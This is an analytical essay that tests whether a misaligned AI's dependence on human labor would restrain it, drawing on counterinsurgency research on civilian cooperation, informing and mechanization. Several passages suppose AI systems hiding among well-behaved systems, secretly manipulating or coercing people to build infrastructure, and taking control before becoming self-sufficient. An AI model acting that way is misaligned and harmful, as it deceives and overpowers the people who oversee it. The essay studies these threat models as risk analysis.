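# Local cooperation in counterinsurgency and AI's dependence on human labor

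## What is being compared?

Counterinsurgency is the effort of a government or an occupying power to defeat an armed movement that hides among the population. Armies with more soldiers, more money and better weapons have lost such wars, and a common explanation is that local people withheld their cooperation by keeping quiet about who the fighters were and obeying only as far as they had to. AI systems depend on people more literally, because people run the power plants, make the chips and replace the parts that fail. If an AI system came to act against human interests while it still needed those people, would it be as vulnerable as an occupying army?

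American experience shows why material strength may not decide a conflict. The U.S. Army's *Counterinsurgency* (2006), a field manual written with the Marine Corps during the Iraq war, contrasts two kinds of opponent. Those who met American forces in open battle, in Panama in 1989 and in Iraq in 1991 and 2003, lost within hours or days. Somali clans in 1993 and Iraqi insurgents from mid-2003 operated close to civilians and came much nearer to getting what they wanted. American forces had superior firepower and surveillance in all of these conflicts.

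### Who stands where

The manual defines an insurgency as an organized movement that tries to overthrow an established government through subversion and armed conflict. The counterinsurgent is the government or occupying power that fights it. An occupier, a foreign power that holds a territory by force, is the closer parallel for AI because the people under it do not regard it as their own government. Cooperation means what people do for a ruler (informing, obeying, working), whatever they think of that ruler.

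A misaligned AI pursues goals that its makers and users did not intend and would reject. In an AI takeover, AI systems gain control over human affairs that people cannot take back. The term "AI takeover" is imprecise. In *Self-sufficient AI* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, finds it confusing enough that she prefers to forecast something more concrete. She also points out that a takeover need not kill everyone.

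After a takeover, the AI would be in the occupier's position and people would be the occupied population. Before a takeover, the roles look closer to reversed, because a misaligned AI is the weaker party and, like an insurgent, its safety depends on nobody picking it out from the many systems that behave as intended. The comparison with occupiers fits best in the period when an AI has power over people but still needs them. Cotra considers it plausible that AI systems might keep firm control of the world while people still did key physical tasks for them.

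### The doctrine that the population decides

Military writers have argued for most of a century that the population decides who wins an insurgency. Mao (1937), in *On Guerrilla Warfare*, a handbook for fighting the Japanese occupation of China, compared the people to water and the troops to fish, and warned that troops who make enemies of the people cannot survive. David Galula, a French officer who had served in Algeria, made it the first of four "laws" in *Counterinsurgency Warfare* (1964) that the counterinsurgent needs the population's support as much as the insurgent does. Robert Thompson, a British official who drew on the wars in Malaya and Vietnam, argued in *Defeating Communist Insurgency* (1966) that a government should put securing people ahead of taking ground or killing enemies. Galula's book probably shaped current American doctrine more than any other historical text, according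 to *David Galula in Algeria* (2023), a chapter in a history of counterinsurgent thought. Under the U.S. Army's 2006 counterinsurgency manual, victory comes when people accept the government as legitimate and stop supporting the insurgency, even passively. The Army has since revised the manual and changed its definition of insurgency, but the Federation of American Scientists judged that the new edition builds on the old one.

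In this account, people can support a side without believing in its cause. Galula's third law is that support is conditional, and he wanted the counterinsurgent to achieve a convincing success early to show that it could win. According to his *Pacification in Algeria, 1956-1958*, a minority favors the counterinsurgent from the start and organizes everyone else, but the majority follows that minority only if people expect the counterinsurgent to win. The U.S. Army manual similarly describes a small active group at each end and a large uncommitted middle.

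This is a problem for anyone who hopes to apply the doctrine to AI. If people cooperate with whoever they expect to win, an AI that looked unbeatable could get a good deal of cooperation, and the population would still decide the contest, but in the AI's favor. More encouragingly, the manual says that the two sides do not need equal support. Disorder is easy to cause, so a government usually needs a solid majority behind it, while a well-supported insurgency may need only a passive population. An AI in the government's position would need more support than its opponents, at least if its power plants and factories were as easy to disrupt as public order.

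### What people think and what they do

The doctrine tends to treat two meanings of "support" as one. In *A Theory of Irregular War I*, a chapter of his study of violence in civil wars, the political scientist Stathis Kalyvas (2006) separated support as an attitude (which side a person prefers) from support as behavior (which side a person helps). The two are connected, but he argues that war weakens the connection because armed men on both sides give people strong reasons to hide what they prefer.

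In one of his examples, a rice farmer in a South Vietnamese village might sit through an antigovernment rally at midnight, playing the outraged peasant while a Communist organizer watched. The next morning the farmer could vote in a local election while the government's hamlet chief watched. The Communists would then report that 90 percent of the villagers supported them, and the village chief would report turnout above 95 percent and near-unanimous support for anti-Communist candidates, but neither report was evidence of what the farmer thought.

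Kalyvas describes another case with an even wider gap between effective rule and popular support. In 1948, Greek Communist rebels kidnapped a BBC correspondent, Kenneth Matthews, who saw the territory they ran. After his release, he told British officials that the rebels administered it simply and effectively, but that he doubted whether more than 1 percent of the people there really favored them. He thought most of the others would settle down under rebel rule if they came to believe it was permanent.

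The comparison with AI depends on what people do, not how they feel. A power station delivers the same electricity whether its operators admire the AI system it supplies, fear it, or don't know it exists. Widespread hatred of an AI would not by itself shut anything down, but people who felt no hostility could still bring down a data center by staying home during an epidemic. Kalyvas quotes the journalist Neil Sheehan on the Vietnamese peasants whose silence protected the guerrillas. Sheehan wrote that whether they were silent out of fear or sympathy "made no practical difference", because the government went without their cooperation either way.

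Attitudes matter because they affect whether people refuse to work for an AI. People who do not think it is dangerous have no reason to refuse. But only an actual refusal can hurt anyone, and whether people who do think it is dangerous will refuse also depends on wages, threats, habit and what everyone else is doing.

### Information and work

A ruler needs at least two things from the people it rules, labor and information about enemies, and arguments about AI often conflate them. A counterinsurgent needs information because it cannot arrest or shoot fighters it cannot tell from civilians. Labor requires everyday obedience, since people have to turn up, follow instructions and not break the machines.

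Kalyvas lists three ways people defect from a ruler, and they affect these needs differently. Informing, or passing information about one side to its rival, is normally done privately by one person, and its effect depends little on how many people do it. The Vietcong were content with one or two secret collaborators in a government-controlled hamlet. Noncompliance covers complaining, dodging taxes, shirking and running away, and whole villages may do it together. Switching sides is done openly and may also involve whole communities.

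Kalyvas treats noncompliance as the mildest of the three, although he warns that it can lead to worse if it goes unpunished. That ranking suits a war in which the decisive shortage is knowledge of who the enemy is. If an AI's decisive shortage were electricians, shirking and flight would be the serious threats, and the danger would grow with the number of people who took part and how hard they were to replace.

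If an army lost because nobody would tell it where the guerrillas slept, its defeat is good evidence about rulers that lack information but much weaker evidence about rulers that lack labor. Some occupiers got plenty of labor while short of information. An AI could also differ from any past occupier in how much it needed each. Cameras and intercepted messages might supply much of what informers used to, but they would not replace the workers who repair transformers.

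### When an AI would need nobody

In principle, AI could stop depending on human work. Cotra calls this end point a self-sufficient AI population, meaning a set of AI systems and their supporting physical infrastructure that could keep copying itself indefinitely "if every human being suddenly dropped dead".

Just to keep running, the AI systems would have to use robots to maintain and eventually replace their power supply, chips and buildings. They could grow at first by making their software more efficient and fitting more copies onto the same hardware, but Cotra expects those gains to run out. After that, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power sources. Over longer periods, they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and protect themselves against rare disasters such as geomagnetic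 storms.

Capability alone would not meet this definition, because developers could build an AI system able to do all of these jobs and then not use it for all of them. Cotra gives the example of a world in which people still build and maintain the power plants by hand, although AI-operated robots could do it. If everyone died in that world, the AI systems might be unable to build enough robots before the grid failed, though she allows that they might find some creative solution. The comparison therefore depends on what AI systems and robots are actually doing in mines, factories and power stations, as well as what they could do in a demonstration. Cotra doubts that the gap between ability and use would last, because she expects AI companies and chipmakers to automate their own operations as fast as they can, at most a couple of years after the abilities exist. That is a guess about how firms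 behave, and it could be wrong in industries further from AI, where the incentive is weaker.

There also probably won't be a clear day when AI stops needing people. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a 2026 conversation with the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra expects an ambiguous period in which robots do most of the work, people do occasional tasks, and nobody knows quite how replaceable those people are. Weaker milestones may be more useful to policymakers. One that Cotra and Lee discuss is an AI population that relies on a limited number of unskilled people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow the AI's instructions. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. Once that number fell to thousands or hundreds, she argues, a small group of coerced or willing helpers could be enough. The two disagree sharply about dates. Cotra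 thinks full self-sufficiency is more likely than not within ten years, while Lee puts the chance at less than 10 percent within twenty.

An AI that wants to go on existing would have to become self-sufficient before killing everyone, because until then it would depend on human labor to survive. It could take control of people earlier, though, and make them build the infrastructure it still lacked.

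### The argument in four premises

Put as strongly as it reasonably can be, the case that dependence would restrain a misaligned AI runs as follows.

1. Rulers who need people's cooperation can be hurt when people withdraw it.
2. AI systems need human work.
3. People could recognize the threat from a misaligned AI and withhold that work together.
4. The need for human work would last long enough to matter.

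If all four hold, an AI that moved against people too early would risk losing the machinery it runs on, which gives it a reason to hold back. Any one of them could fail even if the others hold, so the following sections test each separately.

The first has a long history outside military writing. Gene Sharp's *Waging Nonviolent Struggle* (2005), a study of strikes, boycotts and civil disobedience, applies it even to punishment: a ruler can punish the disobedient only because some subjects still obey, and the punishment works only if it changes what people do. An AI that relied on human police would depend on obedience in the same way, but one with armed drones might not, or might depend on it less. It also matters what "hurt" covers, since a ruler can suffer badly from strikes and sabotage and still stay in power.

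The second premise is plainly true at present. The open questions are which jobs are involved, how many people can do them, and how quickly their absence would have an effect.

The third requires the most. People would have to know that they were working for a misaligned AI, and an AI that understood its position would try to keep them from knowing. Cotra notes that it might get its infrastructure by manipulating people, perhaps in secret. People would also have to be willing to accept the consequences of refusing, and enough of them would have to refuse at the same time. The evidence from civil wars is discouraging on this last point. Kalyvas reports estimates that only about 5 percent of a population gives an armed side active and committed support, and he describes most of the rest as having weak preferences and a strong interest in survival.

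The fourth premise depends on how quickly automation proceeds compared with how quickly people can organize. Ten years of dependence would give people time to notice what was happening, argue about it and act. If a few months of forced labor were enough to finish building the robots, the argument would lose most of its force, because the work would be done before anyone had called a strike.

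## Why do counterinsurgents need information from local people?

Even an army that could destroy any enemy it met may rarely find one, because insurgents live among civilians and dress like them. Soldiers who walk through a village cannot tell who is who, which Kalyvas calls the identification problem. According to a CIA estimate he cites, fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small-unit operations in Vietnam between 1966 and 1968 led to contact with insurgents. In one month of 1964, 72,794 minor operations led to 406 contacts, or about one for every 180 operations.

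These figures probably overstate how hard it is to tell insurgents from civilians. Some patrols must have gone to places with no insurgents, and jungle hides even insurgents who don't look like farmers. But other wars also suggest that money and soldiers are a poor substitute for knowing who the enemy is. Peru spent more than $10 million in 1965 to defeat about a hundred poorly armed guerrillas. In 1993 MI5, the British domestic intelligence service, revealed that 44 percent of its budget went toward fighting the Irish Republican Army (IRA), which had around 600 fighters.

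Insurgents who hide among civilians depend on their neighbors' silence. A Pakistani officer who served in Bangladesh complained that a rebel could throw his gun into a field and start working like an innocent farmer. That may fool a foreign soldier, but it is less likely to fool the neighbors. If they talk, the insurgents are in serious trouble, because they are the weaker side in an open fight. Between 1942 and 1944, the French resistance lost more people through betrayal in its own ranks than through German action.

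### What an informer risks

An armed group that can't identify its enemies could punish whole villages or ethnic groups instead, but this often backfires, as Kalyvas argued in *The Paradox of Terrorism in Civil War* (2004). A woman who may be shot whether or not she helps the rebels gains nothing by refusing, and she may be safer under their protection. Selective violence, which targets individuals for what they have done, gives her a reason to refuse, but the group has to know what individuals have done. The group's main source of this information is denunciation, in which a civilian names a suspected enemy.

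Kalyvas built his theory around when civilians will provide information. He divides territory into five zones, according to how completely each side controls it.

| Zone | Who controls it | Risk of informing the government | Violence Kalyvas expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Government, fully | Low, because rebels can rarely retaliate | Little by the government; any rebel violence is indiscriminate |
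| 2 | Government, mostly | Moderate, because the government can usually protect informers | Selective violence by the government |
| 3 | Both sides equally | High, because rebels can reach the informer | Little selective violence by either side |
| 4 | Insurgents, mostly | Very high, because the government offers little protection | Selective violence by the insurgents |
| 5 | Insurgents, fully | Close to suicidal | Little by the insurgents; any government violence is indiscriminate |

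An example with two neighbors shows where the pattern comes from. One supports the government and the other supports the rebels. The government supporter would get some satisfaction, x, from denouncing the other and having him killed. But the victim's family can probably guess who informed, and can take revenge by denouncing the informer to the rebels. If the chance of this is q and the harm of being killed is y, denouncing is worthwhile only if x is greater than q times y. In a simulation, Kalyvas sets x at 33 and y at 100, so the government supporter informs only if the chance of retaliation is below 33%.

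The chance of reprisal depends on who controls the village. Where the government dominates, the rebels can rarely retaliate, so government supporters talk while rebel supporters keep quiet. Where the rebels dominate, the reverse is true. Where control is evenly split, neither side can protect its supporters, and neighbors don't inform on each other for fear of retaliation by the other's family. Kalyvas compares this to the standoff between nuclear powers that can destroy each other.

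The armed group then decides whether to act on the names it gets. Where it has full control, it may get plenty of names, but it has little reason to kill because the enemy is absent, hardly anyone can be helping them, and most accusations are probably false. At parity, the group badly wants names but gets none. Killing should be most likely in zones 2 and 4, where one side is strong enough to protect informers but still has enemies to find. The most fiercely contested villages should therefore see fairly little violence.

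People in zone 3 do cooperate with the armed groups. Kalyvas expects many of them to help both sides at once, as long as the help does not include denouncing anyone. An army there might get food, taxes and labor without learning the name of anyone who helps its enemy.

The argument depends on the victim's family being able to guess who talked, which is a reasonable assumption in a village. Armed groups in most civil wars have used informers who wear hoods while pointing out suspects, but in one Greek village so many people recognized the hooded man that he had to take the hood off. Retaliation would be harder in a large city or with an anonymous telephone line, and people at parity might talk more freely.

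### How bad information can still work

Much of what informers say is false. They use armed groups to settle quarrels over land, debts and marriages, and the groups know it. An American officer in Iraq said that of a hundred tips his unit had received from Iraqi intelligence, one had worked out. In Peru, special courts convicted hundreds of innocent people of helping the Shining Path rebels, and by the summer of 2000 the authorities had released 1,089 of them.

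Checking accusations against each other would help, but it takes a working bureaucracy and a good deal of control, which are scarce in a war. Getting people to discuss accusations openly is no easier. American commanders in the Iraqi town of Tal Afar planned to show local sheiks a list of 1,400 people with possible insurgent connections and ask which of them were insurgents. They dropped the idea because few sheiks would confirm or deny anything in front of other Iraqis.

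Even so, killing the wrong people can deter others. The historian Peter Hart studied British police archives on the IRA's campaign of 1916 to 1923 and concluded that most of the people it shot as informers had never informed. British intelligence reached a similar view in 1921 but judged the campaign highly effective. Kalyvas's explanation is that other people knew the IRA had local agents but could not tell whether a victim had secretly informed, so they found it safest to assume that he had.

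An armed group needs less accurate information to frighten people than to catch fighters. It can frighten people as long as they believe it usually knows whom it is punishing, but a raid on the wrong address is wasted.

### Why control produces cooperation

In the doctrine of Galula and the U.S. Army manual, counterinsurgents first win people's support, and those people then help them gain control. Kalyvas argues that once a war is under way, control mostly leads to cooperation instead. When an army drives out the rebels by force, people start to cooperate with it, including people who preferred the rebels. If the army stays long enough, some of them may come to prefer it.

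His evidence is many cases in which people supported whichever side had troops in their area. During the American Revolution, support for the British was strong along the coast and in the river valleys that British forces could reach, and faded where they seldom appeared. In the occupied Soviet Union, a Soviet agent reported in 1942 that people were against the partisans wherever the partisans were not active. The following year, after his unit had driven the Germans out of an area, a partisan wrote that the population there, hostile when the unit arrived, now supported it.

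In occupied France, for example, young men who wanted to avoid compulsory labor in Germany tended to join the Resistance if they lived in the countryside. In cities, they tended to join the Milice, a militia that fought for the collaborationist government. One historian who studied judicial records estimated that only about 5 percent of the militia's members had joined out of conviction. Between a quarter and a third had joined to escape the labor draft.

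People tend to cooperate with the side that controls their area because it can protect those who help it and punish those who help its enemy. Winning loyalty in other ways also becomes harder as a war goes on, because fighting ruins the local economy and most people care above all about surviving. Kalyvas thinks grievances matter too. In Mozambique, thousands of people joined the RENAMO rebels because they hated the new villages into which the government had moved them, but only after RENAMO had shut out the army. People in Tanzania hated their new villages just as much, but they did not rebel because no armed group was challenging the state.

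Examples alone cannot settle whether control leads to cooperation or cooperation leads to control, because some towns surely welcomed an army before it arrived. Kalyvas accepts that the two reinforce each other, and that people's preferences before a war help decide who controls what at the start. But if he is even partly right that control leads to cooperation, an occupier can get help without being liked, provided it has enough force to stay in a place and protect its informers there. In most civil wars neither side has enough troops to do this everywhere, so both rely on informers to make up for the shortage. A ruler with enough soldiers to watch every village would rely on informers much less.

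### The Argolid and later tests

In *Empirics II* (2012), Kalyvas tested the theory in the Argolid, a region of southern Greece that went through the Greek Civil War in the 1940s. He used interviews, court archives and secondary sources to reconstruct the war in every village, so that he could compare who had controlled each village with the kind of violence that took place there. The people of the Argolid were fairly alike in background and wealth, which makes it less likely that some other difference between villages explains the pattern. He also found that villages whose people had often taken each other to court before the war were not more violent during it.

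Kalyvas describes the results as broadly supportive of his theory, but some villages did not fit it. Some were more peaceful than predicted. He suggests that when people there had got through one dangerous period without denouncing each other, they felt bound to return the favor the next time, even when denouncing would have been safe. Others were more violent than predicted, apparently because people wanted revenge badly enough to ignore the danger. These explanations are plausible, but he arrived at them after seeing which villages did not fit, so they would need testing somewhere else.

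A second test used data from the American military's Hamlet Evaluation System, which recorded who controlled each hamlet during the Vietnam War. *Micro-Level Studies of Violence in Civil War* (Kalyvas 2012), a review of later research, reports that the Vietcong used selective violence much more often in hamlets they mostly controlled than in hamlets that they fully controlled, that were evenly contested, or that the government held. American and South Vietnamese forces bombed and shelled most heavily the hamlets under full Vietcong control, where they would have had the fewest informers. Both findings match the table above.

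Other tests have given the theory less support, finding that armed groups could target individuals or gather intelligence in areas they did not fully control. Gonzalo Vargas studied the Colombian city of Barrancabermeja, where right-wing paramilitaries took neighborhoods from left-wing guerrillas. The paramilitaries could identify individuals even in areas that the guerrillas nearly controlled, where civilians should have been too frightened to talk. They got their information mainly from guerrillas who had changed sides. In the West Bank and Gaza, Ravi Bhavnani and two co-authors found that Israel used selective violence more in areas that Palestinian factions largely controlled, which they attributed to the huge difference in power between the two sides. Rex Douglass re-examined the Vietnam War and found that the government obtained intelligence even in contested and rebel areas, where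 fear of retaliation should have kept people silent.

Kalyvas concludes that a side with overwhelming resources can get information even if no civilians volunteer it. It can interrogate prisoners, recruit defectors or threaten to punish a whole community unless somebody talks. The identification problem is worst for a ruler strong enough to hold the towns but too weak to control every neighborhood, and an AI that had taken over might not be in that position.

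Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa (2025), in *Fearon–Kalyvas Model*, object to how such studies treat control. Kalyvas takes it as given, determined mostly by geography and military strength, but armed groups often settle it between themselves. In the Vietnamese village of Binh Nghia, the government's militia ruled by day and the Vietcong collected taxes at night, an arrangement both sides kept up for as long as it suited them. They reason that a group will accept partial control when it expects violence against civilians to work well, and will otherwise fight for full control. Partial control and selective killing would then occur together partly because both depend on how well killing works. A study that simply compares zones would overstate how much partial control itself contributes to selective killing. Their argument is theoretical and does not measure the size of this error in Greece or Vietnam.

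### Buying information with services

A ruler can also make people more willing to talk by giving them a reason to want its side to win. *Can Hearts and Minds Be Bought?* (Berman, Shapiro and Felter, 2011) models this idea with three players: a government, a rebel group and a community that knows who the rebels are. Felter was a U.S. Army officer before he was an academic, and the model closely follows the Army's counterinsurgency doctrine.

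The government chooses how much military effort to make, m, and how many services to provide, g, such as clean water, schools or policing. At the same time the rebels choose how much violence, v, to attempt against the government. The community sees all this and decides how much information to share, i, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability that the government ends up in control of the area is

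p = h(m) · i

where h(m) rises from 0 toward 1 as military effort increases, with each additional bit of effort adding less than the last. Because the two terms multiply, effort is worth nothing without information. If i is 0, p is 0, however many soldiers the government sends.

Whether the community informs depends on which outcome it would rather live with. If the government wins control, people get the services, but they also have to put up with a government that they may dislike. Call the strength of their leaning toward the rebels n. If the rebels win control, people get no services and suffer from the violence, because they are caught in crossfire or because they value what the rebels attack. They share everything they know if

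n < g + v

and otherwise they share nothing. Violence is on the government's side of this inequality. The more the rebels attack, the more people want to be rid of them, so rebels who depend on silence have to hold back.

The government does not know n exactly, so it can only estimate the chance that people will inform. Suppose that n is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10, v is 2 and h(m) is 0.8. With services at 3, the community informs if n is below 5. The chance of that is 50 percent, so p is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. If the government raises services to 5 while violence stays the same, the threshold rises to 7, the chance of informing rises to 70 percent, and p becomes 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. With services left at 3, even enough military effort to raise h(m) to 1 would have increased p only to 0.50.

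Better services would soon reduce violence, because rebels attempt fewer attacks when somebody is more likely to inform on them. The government wants less violence, but the drop also takes away one of the community's reasons for informing. If violence (v) fell from 2 to 1 in the example, the chance of informing would fall back to 60 percent and p to 0.48.

### Why an indifferent ruler would provide services

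The government in this model cares only about limiting the damage from rebel attacks and its own spending on soldiers and services, not about the community. In the example, one more unit of services raises p by 0.08. If successful attacks would do 100 worth of damage to the government, that unit is worth 8 to it, and it will keep adding services until the next unit costs more than 8. It provides services such as water and schools because it needs information from the people who receive them. Berman and colleagues suggest that this may describe an occupying power particularly well, since it may worry more about the violence than about the local people.

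A misaligned AI could be a ruler of this kind. It might place no value on human welfare and still keep people fed and supplied as long as it needed information from them. In the model, though, its reason to provide for them is only as strong as that need. If the AI could learn the same things from intercepted calls, providing more services would no longer raise p, so it would have no reason to do so.

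The result also depends on people losing the services if the rebels take control. If they got the same services under either side, the services would give them no reason to prefer the government. Officers seem to make aid conditional in roughly this way. In a survey of 210 officers and officials who ran small aid projects in Afghanistan, 61 percent said they would have halted a project if local people had increased their support for antigovernment groups. Some services, such as roads, are hard to take back, so they should be less effective at getting people to share information.

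Berman and colleagues assume that informers stay anonymous, so in the basic version of their model people decide whether to inform based on which side they would rather live under. Kalyvas assumes that neighbors will guess who informed, which makes the decision depend on whether the informer would survive. Each model probably fits some places better than others. A new well is unlikely to persuade anybody to inform in Kalyvas's zone 4, where informers tend to be killed, but it might where the army can already protect them. This may be why Berman and colleagues' model fits Iraq better after 2006, when American troops moved out of large bases and into the neighborhoods.

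### The evidence from Iraq

Berman and colleagues tested the model on Iraq's 104 districts over ten half-year periods from 2004 to 2008. They counted 168,730 attacks on Coalition and Iraqi forces in American military records. To measure services, they used about 30,000 projects worth roughly $3.1 billion, nearly all of it from the Commander's Emergency Response Program (CERP), a fund that let officers in the field pay for local needs.

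Each additional dollar of spending per resident was associated with about two more attacks per 100,000 people. But commanders sent money to violent places, so a comparison between districts is weak evidence of what the money did. The researchers therefore tested whether attacks within each district fell in the half-years when spending there rose. This removes the influence of anything fixed about a district, such as its terrain or a lasting sympathy for the rebels. They also allowed violence in Sunni areas to change differently from year to year, and they adjusted for each district's own trend and for recent changes in its violence.

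Measured this way, each dollar spent per resident was associated with about 1.1 fewer attacks per 100,000 people in a half-year. The effect was indistinguishable from zero from 2004 to 2006, but grew to 1.59 fewer attacks in 2007 and 2008. The average district had 58.6 attacks per 100,000 residents in a half-year, so at the 2007–2008 rate it would have taken about $37 per resident to offset them all. That is three and a half times what the programs spent on average, and the effect should not be expected to stay proportional to spending at that level.

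Per dollar spent, CERP projects of up to $50,000 were associated with a reduction in attacks six or seven times as large as that for bigger CERP projects. Above $50,000, officers needed approval from further away and a signed agreement from a local official, so smaller projects were more likely to reflect what a battalion had learned about the people around it. The roughly nine-tenths of American reconstruction spending outside CERP did not detectably reduce violence.

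The main worry about these results is that something else changed in the same districts at the same time. The most obvious possibility is troop numbers, since the American "surge" of early 2007 brought both more soldiers and new tactics. The researchers had no direct measure of troop numbers in each district, so they used spending on large projects, which need guarding, as a stand-in. Controlling for this spending hardly changed the estimate for small projects. The results also held when they left out Baghdad, where most of the additional troops went. These checks are fairly reassuring about troops, but less so about tactics. Officers may also have started more small projects where they could see that things were calming down.

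A more basic gap is that the study has no data on information from local people. It shows that attacks fell as spending rose, but people might have attacked less because they had jobs, because they were less angry or because the projects had bought off their leaders. There is some evidence against the jobs explanation, since districts with more unemployment had fewer attacks, but the researchers acknowledge that they cannot rule out such alternatives altogether.

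The attack records omit some attacks and include some violence that had nothing to do with the insurgency. A battalion that came under fire forty times in three days might report thirty incidents. In central Baghdad in 2006, a battalion used CERP money to pay for garbage collection, and gunmen soon attacked the trucks. They were working for the owner of a rival garbage company that wanted the contract. Both kinds of error would tend to hide any benefit of the spending.

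### Anbar and the supply of tips

In Anbar, a mostly Sunni province in western Iraq, information from residents seems to have greatly reduced violence. American and Iraqi forces did not know whom to look for. Residents had known for years who the insurgents were, but they lacked the will or the weapons to resist them. In late spring 2006 some local leaders decided to turn against the foreign militants and share what they knew. Violence rose in June and July, then fell steadily until the end of 2007 and stayed low.

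Berman and colleagues treat this as a drop in n, the community's leaning toward the rebels, caused by something outside the model. That leaves open why the leaders changed their minds. Attacks in Sunni areas began to fall before the surge and before the nationwide change in tactics, which counts against the view that either one started the decline. But according to some reports, units in Anbar had already begun to spread out, patrol on foot and work with local leaders during 2006. If so, better protection may have made it safer to talk, and the case would support Kalyvas's account as much as it supports a change of heart.

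Local people can also stop providing information. In one account of the Vietnam War that Kalyvas quotes, South Vietnamese intelligence in the countryside declined once the government could no longer protect its agents. People who had informed for money or revenge decided that it was no longer worth risking their lives.

A government can also drive informers away by its own violence. In an extension of their model, Berman and colleagues find that when government forces kill civilians, the effect is like a shift in people's leanings toward the rebels. In the earlier example, if such deaths raised n by 1 across the whole range, the chance of informing with services at 3 would fall from 50 to 40 percent, and p from 0.40 to 0.32. In *The Effect of Civilian Casualties on Wartime Informing* (2021), Andrew Shaver and Jacob Shapiro used declassified data on tips to Coalition forces and found that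 Iraqis gave fewer tips after Coalition forces killed civilians and more after insurgents did. This evidence is more direct than the spending study's, because it counts acts of informing instead of inferring them from a fall in attacks. However, a count of tips does not measure how many were true, and if the officer who found one good tip in a hundred was typical, a large change in the number of tips could mean a small change in what an army knows.

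## Does local cooperation decide who wins?

If information from civilians wins these wars, armies that get more of it should win more often. But an army could collect thousands of good tips and still lose because voters at home had tired of the war, or collect very few and win by emptying the countryside. Defenders of the doctrine also tend to treat several claims as one, though some could be true and others false. They hold that a counterinsurgent cannot win without local cooperation, often that it cannot win without being popular, and sometimes that cooperation is enough to win.

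### Fewer wins after the First World War

In *Rage Against the Machines*, Lyall and Wilson (2009) compiled a list of 286 insurgencies between 1800 and 2005. To qualify, a war had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side. The insurgents also had to fight mainly as guerrillas, avoiding open battle and seeking the allegiance of at least some civilians. The list excludes wars still going on at the start of 2006, including the American wars in Iraq and Afghanistan.

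They coded each result as a win, draw or loss for the government. In a win, the government destroyed the insurgent organization or ended the war without political concessions. In a draw, it met some of the insurgents' demands, as Colombia did when it let the M-19 guerrillas disarm and become a political party. In a loss, it gave in to all or nearly all of their demands, as the United States did in Vietnam and the Soviet Union in Afghanistan. Battle results did not affect the coding, so a government whose army won every battle could still be coded as losing the war.

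Great powers won about 81 percent of these wars before the First World War and 40 percent after it. Other governments' win rate fell from 80 percent to 33 percent. A draw counts as a failure to win in both sets of figures, and draws have become more common since the 1960s, so part of the fall comes from governments that settled. The record also includes only 105 cases from before 1900. But in the missing wars, an empire probably wiped out its opponents so thoroughly that little evidence survived, and adding those wars would make the fall steeper.

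Before 1918, governments with a larger share of the world's soldiers, military spending, industry and population were more likely to win. After that, Lyall and Wilson found no significant link between this kind of strength and victory. Mountains made no detectable difference in either period.

### What armies learned by living off the land

Their explanation is mechanization, the replacement of soldiers by vehicles and machines. A nineteenth-century army bought, requisitioned or looted most of its food, water and fodder from the people around it. To do this, it had to know who owned what, who was feuding with whom, and who could be bribed or bullied. In the process it learned the local language and politics. Most of its men were infantry, so it could also keep many of them among the population.

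An army that runs on fuel and spare parts has to bring them from home, because villages can't supply them. Many of its soldiers drive, repair and guard vehicles, and it tends to live on large bases away from civilians. It can cover more ground with fewer people, but it meets fewer local people and has more trouble telling insurgents from civilians. Lyall and Wilson call this "information starvation". The army then punishes the wrong people, which helps the insurgents recruit.

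In this account, needing local people made armies stronger, because getting supplies from them also brought in information. When armies no longer needed the supplies, they lost the information too, which nobody had planned for. A misaligned AI could face a similar loss. Each mine or power station it handed over to robots would leave it with fewer workers who could refuse to cooperate, but also fewer people who might accidentally reveal what their neighbors were planning. How much that would matter depends on what other sources of information it had.

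Nineteenth-century armies may have won because nobody stopped them from massacring or starving their opponents, rather than because they knew whom to punish. Many were extremely brutal, and their foraging was often plain robbery. Armies that supplied themselves partly by rail, and so had less contact with civilians, did somewhat worse than those that only foraged, which is some evidence that information from civilians helped armies win. But only 22 wars involved railways, and the estimated 18 percent reduction in the chance of winning is not clearly different from zero.

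The evidence from after 1917 is better because it compares armies with different amounts of equipment. Lyall and Wilson sorted countries' militaries into four groups by their number of soldiers per tank or other armored vehicle. The least mechanized militaries had more than 834 soldiers per vehicle, and the most mechanized had between 11 and 108. Moving from the least mechanized group to the most mechanized cut a government's expected chance of winning by about 50 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from 7 to 89 percent, so the true effect could be small or very large.

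The difference is starker for helicopters. Since 1945, governments that used more than 25 of them won 4 of 32 wars, and the rest won 41 of 103. But governments may send helicopters to wars they are already struggling to win.

### Two divisions in northern Iraq

Lyall and Wilson compared two American divisions that occupied neighboring parts of northern Iraq in 2003 and 2004. They wanted to examine directly whether mechanized armies lose because they lack information, which national statistics cannot show.

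| | 101st Airborne Division | 4th Infantry Division |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | 20,000 | 17,000 |
| Soldiers per vehicle | 68 | 10 |
| Iraqis in its area | 6.4 million | 3.4 million |
| Daily patrols | 200 to 250, mostly on foot | 169, mostly in vehicles, by a task force of 35,000 that included the division |
| Daily arrests | 11 | 33 |
| Soldiers killed | 84 in 12 months | 34 in 10 months |

The 101st received no tips from local collaborators in May 2003, about 150 a week by September and 370 a week by January. It used these tips to raid particular people and weapons caches. The 4th Infantry arrested three times as many people, but the Army's inspector general concluded that its soldiers were seizing whole villages because they could not tell who mattered. The 4th was also attacked at the highest known rate of any American division in Iraq, and the rate rose while attacks on the 101st declined.

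The 101st gathered information on foot, which made its soldiers easier to kill. Its death rate was higher even after allowing for its size and longer tour. Lyall and Wilson see a trade-off, since whatever protects soldiers from the population also keeps them from learning about it.

They describe the comparison as suggestive, and there are good reasons for caution. The 4th Infantry's area included Tikrit, Saddam Hussein's birthplace and the home of many of his generals, while the 101st's area had 70,000 Kurdish fighters whose leaders sided with the Americans. The city of Sharqat offers a partial check, though only in one place, because a river divided it between the two divisions. Its mayor repeatedly asked for the 101st to take over the 4th's half, where lawlessness was growing. The 101st also had 161 helicopters to the 4th's 96, so the more successful division was the more mechanized one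 by that measure.

### Is it the machines or how armies use them?

The national measure has a similar weakness. It counts the vehicles a country owned the year before a war, whether or not it sent them to the war. A government that left its tanks at home and sent only infantry would still count as highly mechanized.

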